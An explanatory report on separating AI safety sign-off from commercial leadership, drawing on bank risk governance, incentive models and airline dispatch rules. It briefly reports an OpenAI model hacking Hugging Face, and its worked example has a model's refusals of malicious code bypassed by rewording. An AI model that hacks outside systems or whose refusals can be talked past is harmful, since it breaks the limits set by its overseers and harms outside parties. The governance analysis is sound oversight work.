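# Separating safety sign-off from commercial leadership in organisations that develop AI

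## What safety sign-off is and who takes part in it

Safety sign-off is a recorded decision, by a named person or body, that an activity may go ahead because its risks are acceptable. Airlines, banks, nuclear operators and medicine makers have long used forms of it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide who may declare a system safe enough to train, use or release, and whether that person may also belong to the commercial leadership, the executives responsible for revenue, growth, product and launch dates.

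In AI, the problem is sharpest at frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines a frontier model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models in capability. His usual examples of developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. A framework might, for instance, require stronger protection against theft before anyone outside the company uses a model that can give real help with a biological weapon. The early frameworks that Schuett read, from 2023 and 2024, committed the three companies to pause when their safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. He also noted that because a pause is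 extremely costly, the people who judge the safeguards have strong reasons to find them adequate.

### Kinds of authority

Operational authority is the power to start, run, delay or stop an activity from day to day. Safety authority is the power to refuse the activity, set conditions on it or stop it on safety grounds. One person can hold both. A head of research who can launch a training run has operational authority, while a safety officer who can forbid the run has safety authority, even if the officer cannot launch anything.

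In regulated industries, the accountable executive is the one person, usually the chief executive, who controls the money and answers for safety as a whole (European aviation rules use the term accountable manager). The Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the US rule for airlines and many aircraft makers, requires this person to have final authority over operations, control the money and staff they require, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. It also requires the company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. An accountable executive nearly always belongs to the commercial leadership. Combining control of the budget with responsibility for safety makes it hard for this person to pass the blame to subordinates, but it does not by itself shield a more junior signer from commercial pressure.

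A required post is a position that a law, a licence or a company policy requires an organisation to fill with a qualified, named person. For example, *§ 125.25 Management personnel required*, in the eCFR (the online text of US federal regulations), requires applicants for one type of aircraft operating certificate to have at least a director of operations and to set out that person's duties and authority.

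### Advising, approving, vetoing and stopping

A person's powers are a better guide than their job title to whether they can prevent a release. The four powers to distinguish are advising, approving, vetoing, and stopping something already running.

An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision-maker may disregard. An approver has to agree before an activity can begin, so it cannot go ahead if they do not respond. A veto is a refusal that others at the same level of the organisation cannot override. If someone has only a veto, the launch proceeds unless they object. Someone with formal power to stop an activity also needs the technical means to do so, such as the credentials to cut off users' access, and permission to use them before anyone has called a meeting.

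Approval and veto are the easiest powers to confuse, because withholding a signature looks like refusing a release. Suppose a company's policy requires the signature of any one vice president. If the vice president for safety declines to sign, the head of product can ask another vice president, and the release can still go ahead. The vice president for safety therefore has the power to approve a release but not to veto it. The two powers also differ when a post is vacant. A release that needs a particular officer's approval must wait until the post is filled, while a release subject only to that officer's veto can proceed.

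### Decisions that can need a signature

A company can ask for a signature at several points in a model's life, and the signer accepts a different risk at each.

- Starting a large training run. Overall performance improves fairly predictably with scale, but Schuett notes that particular capabilities can appear abruptly (some researchers dispute this). The signer accepts the risk of a model that nobody has yet been able to test.
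- Testing with internet or tool access. A model that can browse, run code or send messages during a test can affect people outside the company, so the safety test is itself a hazardous activity.
- Internal deployment, which means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list misuse by insiders, theft and harmful autonomous action among the dangers here. Outside reviewers, they find, mostly do not look at this stage.
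- Public release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access later. A company that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back.
- Continued operation after an incident. Some capabilities come to light long after release, and the original signature then rests on evidence that no longer holds. Somebody has to decide afresh.

Public release gets most of the attention, although by then a model may have been used inside the company for months. Time is short at every stage. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, but Schuett says OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4.

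### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management using a model called the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international committee of bank supervisors, describes the model in its usual form. The first line is the business units, which own and manage the risks they take. The second line is the risk management and compliance staff, who monitor and report on risk across the whole bank. The risk managers must do this independently of the business units. The third line is internal audit, which checks the whole arrangement and assures the board of directors that it works.

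Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, sets out who would manage risk in an AI company. Ownership of the risk starts with the research lead in charge of a project or the manager of a single product, passes up through the managers of broader areas, and ends with the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Alongside them, a chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model, though the big companies did seem to have internal auditors. Three years later, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own frameworks.

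Internal audit can loosely mean any check that a company carries out on itself, such as engineers testing their own model. In the strict sense, it is a department that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues for such a department on the grounds that outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are, and might warn, for example, that the method behind an evaluation is flawed.

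An auditor of this kind can examine sign-off itself. Gomez and colleagues list release gates (the points a model cannot pass without permission), escalation routes and override controls among the things to review. Such reviews are cheap and their findings stay valid for a long time, but they can fail to reflect the actual state of the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but still left known software flaws unpatched, which led to a large breach.

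The Three Lines Model gives surprisingly little power to people outside the commercial chain. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) had already dropped "of Defense" from the model's name when it issued a new version on 8 July 2026, as its *Statements of Position* records. According to Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the 2020 version had risk staff "oversee" those who run the activity, while the new one has them provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, prefers the new wording but complains that it now covers half the company, from the finance department to production supervisors. Internal auditors take no management decisions, as Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Because even strong challenge is only advice, a company can fill all three lines with capable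 people and still leave every approval and veto with the executives who want to launch.

There is also no good evidence that the model reduces risk, although it is widely used and provides useful terms for describing sign-off. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk, only studies of internal audit alone. In one of these, a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics add that risk staff may see only what the operating staff choose to show them, and that nobody is really in charge when several people are. Schuett still thinks the model could plausibly work if a company implements it well.

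### Five tests of independence

A signer may look independent on an organisation chart but depend in practice on the people whose project they are asked to approve. Five questions reveal this dependence.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the signer? For a bank's chief risk officer, the BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, assign the approval of both to the board or its risk committee. A head of safety whom the chief executive can remove alone will know it when the signature falls due.
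2. Who sets the signer's pay? Gomez and colleagues want auditors insulated from incentives tied to the development or deployment of models. The same reasoning applies to a signer whose bonus rises with a successful launch.
3. Who controls the budget? A signer without staff or computing time of their own has to rely on tests that the project team designed and ran.
4. What information does the signer see? Gomez and colleagues distinguish four depths of access for auditors: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system documentation; interviews and incident records; and evaluations, logs and code. A signer who gets no further than the reports sees what their writers chose to include.
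5. Who can override the signer, and does the override leave a record? Somebody usually can. It matters a good deal whether that somebody is also responsible for the launch.

The answers are matters of degree, and doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. An outside reviewer does not depend on the company for a job or a bonus, but usually knows less about how its systems work, and the company has security reasons to show an outsider less. The answers can also mislead if they describe only formal arrangements. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and there is no obvious reason why safety officers would be different.

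### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release M, a model that can write and run software. Company policy divides the powers as follows.

| Person | Power | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Advise | Submits the test results with a recommendation |
| Evaluation team | Advise | Tests M separately and reports its findings |
| Head of product | Approve | Signs that M is commercially ready |
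| Head of safety | Approve and veto | Must sign before launch; nobody of equal rank may sign instead |
| Chief executive | Approve | Gives final permission; may override the head of safety in writing |
| Board safety committee | Veto | May block a launch that follows an override |
| Duty engineer | Stop | May cut off access to M at any hour without asking |
| Internal auditor | Advise | Reviews the process afterwards and reports to the board |

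The research lead's file shows M refusing nearly every request for malicious code. The evaluation team finds that rewording a request gets past the refusals about one time in twenty, and recommends a delay but cannot impose one. The head of product, who has promised customers a launch date, signs anyway. The head of safety refuses, then offers to sign on the condition that M launches without the ability to run code on other people's machines.

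The head of product appeals to the chief executive, who could override the refusal. To do so, the chief executive would have to issue a written decision in their own name and copy it to the board committee, which could still block the launch. The chief executive accepts the condition and M launches on time. The outcome might have been different, because the head of safety does only moderately well on the five tests. The board controls the appointment, but the chief executive sets the bonus and the budget.

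Three weeks later, the duty engineer sees a group of accounts using M to produce working attack software and cuts off all access within minutes. The engineer has no authority to restore it. That is a decision about continued operation after an incident, so it needs a new signature from the head of safety. That autumn, the internal auditor reviews the case for the board and discovers that the head of safety had based the first sign-off on a two-page summary written by the research lead.

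## Reasons for and against separating safety from commercial decisions

In the example of model M, the head of product signed because customers expected a launch on a set date. A decent person might have done the same. The case for giving the safety decision to someone else starts from how companies reward people. The gains from a launch come early and are fairly certain, and somebody gets credit for them, while any harms come later and fall partly on people outside the company. Someone whose career depends on the gains will give the harms too little weight, so the company should have someone else assess them.

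### How far the premises hold

The gains from a launch clearly come early. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against developing models that win over customers, while both companies prepared to go public. The gains are not quite certain, because some launches fail, but a company quickly learns which ones did and can promote or pass over the people responsible.

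Harms vary in how soon they appear and whom they affect. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of several incidents described in the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. That harm was immediate but fell on another company. Other dangers stay hidden for years. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, a study of American banks, point out that outsiders struggle to tell a manager who earns high returns through skill from one who takes a risk that has not yet gone wrong.

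The most doubtful premise in the case for separation is that people who gain from launches will neglect the harms. These people have consciences, and often a large stake in the company's survival. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) describes research by Fahlenbrach and Stulz on bank chief executives before the crash of 2008. Banks that gave their chief executives stronger financial incentives did no better in the crash and possibly worse. The chief executives had kept their own shares and lost huge sums, which suggests that they did not see the crisis coming. Other researchers, however, found that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts of performance pay before the banks collapsed.

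Some of the trouble may have come from greed, and some from executives failing to see the risks. A separate safety officer can restrain greedy executives only with real power over them. The officer mainly needs better information than the executives have if the problem is that they don't see the risks.

### Two economic models

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding one task can crowd out another. In their model, an employee divides their time between two tasks, and an hour on either is equally tiring. The employer can measure the results of one, say shipping AI models, but not of the other, say looking for dangers. If the employer pays a bonus for shipping, however small, the employee will spend all their time on shipping, because it earns more and is no more tiring. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract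 in this version of the model has no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's own example was schoolteachers, who might stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores.

The employer can therefore pay a flat salary and ask the employee to divide the time sensibly. The model assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Alternatively, the employer can split the job, paying a large bonus to the person who ships products and a flat salary to the person who looks for dangers. A small laboratory might prefer to keep both tasks in one job. Combining them gets harder once the staff own shares, because the company still rewards launches through the share price even if it cancels launch bonuses.

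Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked why a court hears two partisan lawyers when it could send out one neutral investigator. Their reasoning also applies to launching an AI model. Suppose a company can launch a model fully, launch it with restrictions or hold it back, and restrictions are the default. Evidence of safety favours a full launch, and evidence of danger favours holding the model back. If investigators find both, the evidence cancels out and the company launches with restrictions. The company cannot observe how hard an investigator looked, so it pays a bonus when the investigator's evidence changes the decision.

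If a search on either side succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an investigator who searches only one side has a 60 per cent chance of earning the bonus. An investigator who searches both earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Searching both sides lowers the investigator's expected pay, so no bonus, however large, will motivate them to do it.

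The company could instead assign an advocate to each side and pay each a bonus when their own evidence turns up and the other's does not. If each search has a 40 per cent chance of success, an advocate has a 24 per cent chance of earning the bonus when both search. An idle advocate earns nothing, so a large enough bonus makes both of them search. A bonus can also induce one investigator to look at both sides if searches succeed less than half the time, but at a success rate of 40 per cent the company would expect to pay three times the combined cost of two advocates.

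This is a good argument for hiring a separate person to look for dangers, but not for letting that person decide, because in the model, as in court, someone else weighs the evidence the advocates bring. Advocates also don't want to volunteer evidence that helps the other side, and only the other side's own search corrects for that, so a company with forty people building the case for a launch and two building the case against it is not really following Dewatripont and Tirole's advice.

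### A release worth 100 and an accident costing 2,000

Separation can go wrong even when the argument for it is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Releasing a model earns the company 100. An accident would cost 2,000, of which the company would pay 200 and other people 1,800. Let *p* be the probability of an accident.

The company's expected gain is 100 − 200*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 50 per cent. With everybody's losses included, the expected gain is 100 − 2,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 5 per cent.

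| Accident probability | Company's expected gain | Expected gain counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 80 |
| 5% | 90 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | −300 |
| 50% | 0 | −900 |

Between 5 and 50 per cent, the company profits from releases that do more harm than good. (The sum ignores what users gain. If they gained another 100, the limit would rise from 5 to 10 per cent and the problem would remain.)

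A delay between a release and the discovery of an accident makes the problem worse. Suppose a head of product shares in the company's gains and losses but has an even chance of leaving before an accident comes to light. Their expected loss is then proportional to 100*p*, half the company's, and they expect to gain from release unless an accident is certain. The board may not notice the risk from the record either, because three releases in a row, each with a 20 per cent risk of an accident, will pass without one about half the time.

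Suppose the decision instead belongs to a safety officer whom the company will blame for an accident but never credit for a launch. The officer can only lose by signing, and so refuses whenever the probability of an accident is above zero. At a probability of 1 per cent, that refusal blocks a release worth 80 to everyone combined. The change lowers the maximum accepted probability from 50 per cent to zero, although the right limit is 5 per cent.

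A company can write down the criterion for safety sign-off. The safety officer must sign if the estimated probability of an accident is below 5 per cent, and answers for the quality of the estimate whether or not an accident follows. Other people can then identify a refusal at 1 per cent as a mistake. This is more practical than tuning the officer's rewards to produce the same threshold. An officer who received credit for every launch, and twenty times as much blame for every accident, would also sign at anything below 5 per cent, but no real company can measure out blame that precisely for accidents that may never happen.

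The officer and the head of product will disagree about the estimate, since the officer still has reason to put it high and the head of product to put it low. The company therefore also needs a route of appeal to someone who counts the other 1,800. A chief executive who considers only the company's profit will overrule every refusal below 50 per cent, which brings back the limit that the company set out to replace.

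Making the company pay the full 2,000 would also lower its limit to 5 per cent, without a separate officer. But a company worth 500 can pay at most 500, so its limit would fall only to 20 per cent.

### Objections to a separate officer

An officer outside the project knows less about it than the team does, and access to logs and staff only partly makes up for that. But insiders also miss risks. Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on firms whose senior managers knew about the subprime mortgages on their books but missed further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles and complex securities. An AI company could make a similar mistake if one team tests a model and another later connects it to the internet. Someone has to consider the model and its new access together, and that person need not belong to either team.

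Appointing a safety officer can also lead other staff to stop thinking about safety. A researcher who used to consider misuse may now just fill in a form and send it to the officer. Companies that put safety staff inside research, as OpenAI has done by merging the two, can argue that the people closest to a model should be responsible for its dangers. That is a fair reason to keep safety work with researchers, but they can do this work and still need a separate signature. The research lead can remain responsible for the risk, test for it and write it up, while the officer sends back poor work. Requiring the officer's approval does slow work down. Schuett concedes that even internal audit, which takes no decisions, adds friction.

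The safety check may also come too late. Suppose that, in the worked example, training the model costs 60. Before training, the project is worth 40 to the company, which should drop it if it expects an accident probability above 20 per cent (40 ÷ 200). After training, the 60 is already spent, so the company's limit rises to 50 per cent (100 ÷ 200). A model with a 30 per cent chance of an accident would not have been worth building, but once it exists the company wants to release it. When all the harm is counted, the limit also rises, from 2 to 5 per cent, so even a conscientious officer should accept slightly more risk after training. An officer who first sees M a week before the launch can do little except delay it or let it go ahead. Requiring one signature before training and another before internal use would bring the officer in earlier.

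Finally, the executives may capture the officer, who comes to share their view or keeps quiet to keep the job. Ellul and Yerramilli take seriously the possibility that banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while real power stays with the trading desks. Traders' pay may also reward risk so steeply that no risk officer can restrain them. The usual remedy is to protect the officer's pay, budget and tenure. But an officer who cannot be punished or removed is free to refuse everything, so the written criterion has to guard against timidity as well as capture. Schuett cautions that the value of internal auditors depends on whether the individuals can recognise bad practices. The same applies to safety officers, and no reporting line can give them that ability.

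### Structure or culture

These arguments assume that changing an organisation's structure changes what people do. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that structure creates culture, by which he means the way a group habitually does things. He expects people to care about an issue when their organisation makes someone powerful responsible for it.

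The oil company BP is one of Hopkins's main examples. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had left much of the responsibility for safety to local managers, who also had to meet cost targets. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010, BP set up a central safety function with its own reporting line and staff inside the business units. Hopkins argues that a chief executive who wants a careful company should begin with changes like these, because speeches about values achieve little without them. His evidence is detailed, but it comes largely from companies that had explosions, and researchers are much less likely to study a company that had BP's old structure but no explosion.

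David Robinson blames OpenAI's problems on its culture. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

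Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, agrees with others who left recently that AI companies are not careful enough. But he says the problem needs a deeper remedy than specific rules or new laws (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). He says a culture of very confident people produces a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). OpenAI releases a system, watches for trouble and improves its safeguards. Robinson thinks this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is working more with outside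 evaluators.

Robinson is one unhappy witness, but he was well placed, and he was not the first to make this criticism. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until 2024, complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had at various times a dedicated safety team, a written framework and a safety report for each major launch, yet two people who had helped run these efforts concluded that the company put speed or products first.

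That is a problem for anyone who thinks a safety team and a policy are enough. It is less of a problem for Hopkins, because a company can have both without giving anybody the power to refuse a launch. Robinson's own remedies also include a good deal of structure. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He also wants new science to show that more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching, which no reporting line can provide.

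Hopkins and Robinson differ mainly over what has to change first. Hopkins would change the structure and expect attitudes to follow. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. If he is right, leaders who like that pace will not adopt a structure that slows them down, or will not keep it for long. A company's structure would then depend on its culture, and a study that compared careful and careless companies could easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

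### Evidence from banks

The best measurements come from banks, where researchers have had to deal with exactly this confusion. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. Using company filings from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combines six items:

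- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether this person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the bank's five highest-paid executives;
- how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

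Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in the year. The mean across the sample was 4.7 per cent a day.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis came through it better. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the typical distance of a bank from the average, went with 10.64 per cent lower risk on this measure in 2007 and 2008. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase went with risk that was between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower in the following year, depending on the method. This is a useful but modest reduction, equivalent to the average loss on a bad day falling from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent. Banks with strong risk management also seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities,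 but the link shrank and lost statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for the banks' size.

The 13.2 per cent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years. A fixed culture cannot explain the difference, because a bank that had always been cautious would have been cautious in all of those years. However, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that the banks with the heaviest losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than the rest, as they should have if banks learned from experience. Their risk management stayed weaker over the following decade. This fits fairly well with Robinson's view that a bold company stays bold after a crisis and keeps the controls that suit it.

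A change in the bank's culture is harder to rule out. After a scare, a bank might both cut its risks and appoint a stronger risk officer, even if the officer made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggest that culture cannot be the whole explanation, but they admit that its effect is very difficult to separate from the risk officer's.

Their index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi and colleagues, who did collect this information, compared the governance of 372 US banks in 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and with their return on equity. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Neither having the officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a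 significant difference to share returns.

This evidence for having the risk officer report to the board is limited because it comes from so few banks. Aebi and colleagues had data on reporting lines for only 85 of the 372 banks. The risk officer reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six. One or two unusual banks could sway such a small comparison, and the researchers had no good way to rule out another trait that the seven might have shared. The period studied also favours cautious banks. As the researchers acknowledge, a risk officer strong enough to restrain a bank during a boom may leave its shareholders with lower returns than its rivals' shareholders.

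After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law to test whether these arrangements reduce risk, since it applied even to banks that would not have chosen them. They found no reduction in risk that they could attribute to the committee or the officer. A summary from Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, suggests that other parts of risk management may matter more, or that the banks that stood to benefit may have made the changes before the law required them.

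The studies conflict less than they appear to. Aebi and colleagues also found no effect for risk committees, and all the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. The more promising results concern the officer's standing and reporting line. A law can create a post much more easily than it can give the holder standing, and it cannot guarantee that the post is filled. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for a period before it failed in 2023. Under draft US rules in 2012, the chief risk officer of a large bank would report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director, a trade magazine. None of these studies isolates the effect of that dual reporting line.

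### Differences between banks and AI developers

Banks and AI developers are similar mostly in their incentives. A trader who sells insurance against rare disasters looks brilliant until one happens, and so does a research lead who releases a model with a rare and dangerous fault. The sizes of the effects found in banks are much less likely to apply to AI developers.

One reason is that the bank studies measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, which correspond to the 200 in the worked example. A risk officer who kept those losses low and ignored the 1,800 that fell on outsiders would have scored well on every measure in these studies. Bank failures also harm outsiders, but share returns capture little of that harm.

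A bank's risk officer also has more evidence to work from. Banks can use years of data on loan defaults and price movements to estimate the risk of a large loss, though many still misjudged that risk in 2008. No comparable record exists for a model that might act without permission, so an AI safety officer's estimate of "5 per cent" would rest largely on judgement. This makes the written criterion less precise than it looks and the route of appeal more important.

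Banks can also often reverse a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that banks with strong controls could have started to correct course in 2006, when selling mortgage securities was easier and hedging against losses was relatively cheap. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot undo the release.

Banks also have government supervisors who can back up a risk officer, so the bank studies show at most what a strong officer adds to the supervisors' work. They cannot show whether an AI safety officer with no such supervisor would achieve less, for lack of support, or more, because nobody else is checking.

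Researchers also could not simply repeat the studies on frontier developers, because there are too few developers for a useful statistical comparison. The index would need changing too, because Ellul and Yerramilli inferred a risk officer's power partly from pay, excluding shares and options. In an AI company about to go public, shares may be the largest part of a senior employee's pay, and a safety officer paid generously in shares would have more to gain from the next launch.

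## How airlines divide commercial and operational authority

Airlines separate commercial from safety decisions more precisely than banks do, because American rules specify who may release each flight. The people who plan the flight and fly the aircraft approve its departure, not a separate safety department, and the rules stop commercial staff from making the decision for them.

### Five required posts

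A large US airline must fill five posts with qualified people who work in them full-time. The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (section 119.65 of the aviation regulations) lists a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The airline's manual must name these people and set out their duties and authority. If one of them leaves or is replaced, the airline must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days. The FAA can accept fewer or different posts only if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety.

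Four of the posts require a licence and several years of experience. For an airline that flies large aircraft, the eCFR's *Certification* gives these minimums:

| Post | Licence | Main experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot | 3 of the last 6 years managing flight operations, and 3 years as a captain |
| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot | 3 years as a captain |
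| Director of maintenance | Mechanic, for airframes and engines | 3 of the last 6 years in maintenance or repair, with a year as a supervisor |
| Chief inspector | Mechanic, for airframes and engines, held for 3 years | 3 years in maintenance, with a year as an inspector and a year as a supervisor |
| Director of safety | None specified | None specified |

Candidates send the FAA their résumés and references so it can check that they have the minimum experience, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*. Someone who only just qualifies should give their work history in months as well as years. The FAA can also allow someone who doesn't meet the minimum to take the job if they have comparable experience, and it can withdraw that permission at any time.

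Oddly, the row for the director of safety is blank. Like the other four managers, the director of safety must be qualified through training, experience and expertise, but the post requires no particular licence or number of years' experience. Commuter and charter operators, which follow a separate but related set of rules, must have a director of operations, a director of maintenance and a chief pilot, but not a director of safety. The rules on releasing a flight don't require the director of safety's signature either. An airline may give its director of safety more power, but in law the post is mainly advisory, and other people have the authority to refuse a flight.

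### The accountable executive

The accountable executive ranks above the five managers and is responsible for safety as a whole. The Federal Aviation Administration requires this person to sign the safety policy, review the airline's safety performance regularly and order corrections where it falls short. The executive appoints managers to look for hazards, check that precautions work and report back. The airline must have a confidential system through which employees can report dangers without fear of reprisal.

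An airline's accountable executive, who usually runs the business too, has final authority over its operations. The executive can close a route, ground the whole fleet or replace the director of operations, but cannot sign for a departure in place of the aircraft dispatcher or the captain. A dispatcher holds an FAA certificate, plans flights and follows them from the ground. Under the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, nobody may start a scheduled flight without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, except after a short stop on a domestic route.

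European rules divide the work in a similar way. Under ORO.GEN.210, an airline appoints an accountable manager with the authority to make sure it can pay for all its activities and carry them out lawfully. ORO.AOC.135 requires it to nominate managers for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness, who answer to the accountable manager. ORO.GEN.200 requires a management system with a function that monitors whether the airline complies with the rules. In the official guidance, a safety manager coordinates the search for hazards, and the staff who audit compliance must not audit work they are responsible for. The compliance function resembles the internal audit department that Schuett wants for AI developers, except that its findings go to the accountable manager, who also controls the money, rather than directly to the board.

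### One flight from plan to departure

Suppose an airline has sold 160 seats on a morning flight from Chicago to Denver. The commercial staff chose the departure time, but the eCFR's *Flight Operations* requires the schedule to allow for servicing the aircraft and for the prevailing winds. Managers may cancel the flight in advance for lack of an aircraft or a crew without asking the dispatcher, according to the FAA's guidance on following the rules, *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016).

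Overnight, the maintenance controllers find a faulty instrument. They can postpone the repair only if the instrument is on an FAA-approved list of equipment that the aircraft can safely fly without. Otherwise they take the aircraft out of service.

In the morning, the dispatcher studies the weather along the route and calculates the fuel. If the flight will navigate by instruments, as airline flights normally do, the dispatcher must also name an alternative airport in case the aircraft cannot land at Denver. The dispatcher can skip this only if the forecast from an hour before arrival to an hour after shows clouds no lower than 2,000 feet above the airport and visibility of at least 3 miles. If the weather looks marginal at both Denver and the alternative, the dispatcher must name a second alternative.

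The dispatcher then gives the captain the weather reports and details of any airport problems. The two are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* (section 121.663), they may sign the release only if both believe that the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight, but may not hand over the authority to dispatch it.

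Under section 121.533, the dispatcher must cancel or replan a flight that either the dispatcher or the captain considers unsafe. If the captain distrusts the forecast and the dispatcher thinks it is fine, the captain does not have to persuade the dispatcher. The same applies if the dispatcher is the one with doubts. In the terms used earlier, each has both approval and a veto. An airport manager with 160 passengers waiting can ask when the flight will leave but cannot overrule either of them.

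| Person | Can they stop or delay the flight? | Can they send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial managers | May cancel in advance for lack of aircraft, crew or other resources | No |
| Maintenance controllers | May take the aircraft out of service | No |
| Dispatcher | Yes, and must act on the captain's doubts as well | Only with the captain |
| Captain | Yes | Only with the dispatcher |
| Accountable executive | May suspend flights | No |

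The captain and dispatcher must both agree to any change in the release's terms. An international flight that spends more than six hours on the ground at an intermediate stop needs a new dispatch, and a domestic flight needs new authorisation after an hour.

Some other rules keep commercial business out of the cockpit. Sales staff need special permission from the captain, the airline's management and the FAA to enter the cockpit. While the aircraft taxis, takes off, lands or flies below 10,000 feet (except when cruising), pilots may not call the company about passengers' connections or make announcements that promote the airline.

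The captain and dispatcher sign off a flight as equals, but the captain has more authority after take-off. The captain must not continue towards an airport if either of them thinks the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain judges that nothing else is safer. An FAA legal interpretation (2010) confirmed that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's decision. The dispatcher may declare one only when unable to reach the captain. The captain has the final say because someone must decide when there is no time to agree, and the captain can see the instruments. Whoever declares an emergency and departs from the rules must send the FAA a written report.

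Charter and other unscheduled flights need no dispatcher. The captain shares responsibility with the director of operations, who may delegate the task but remains responsible for it. The second opinion therefore comes from a senior manager or their delegate, who is closer to the airline's commercial leadership than a dispatcher is.

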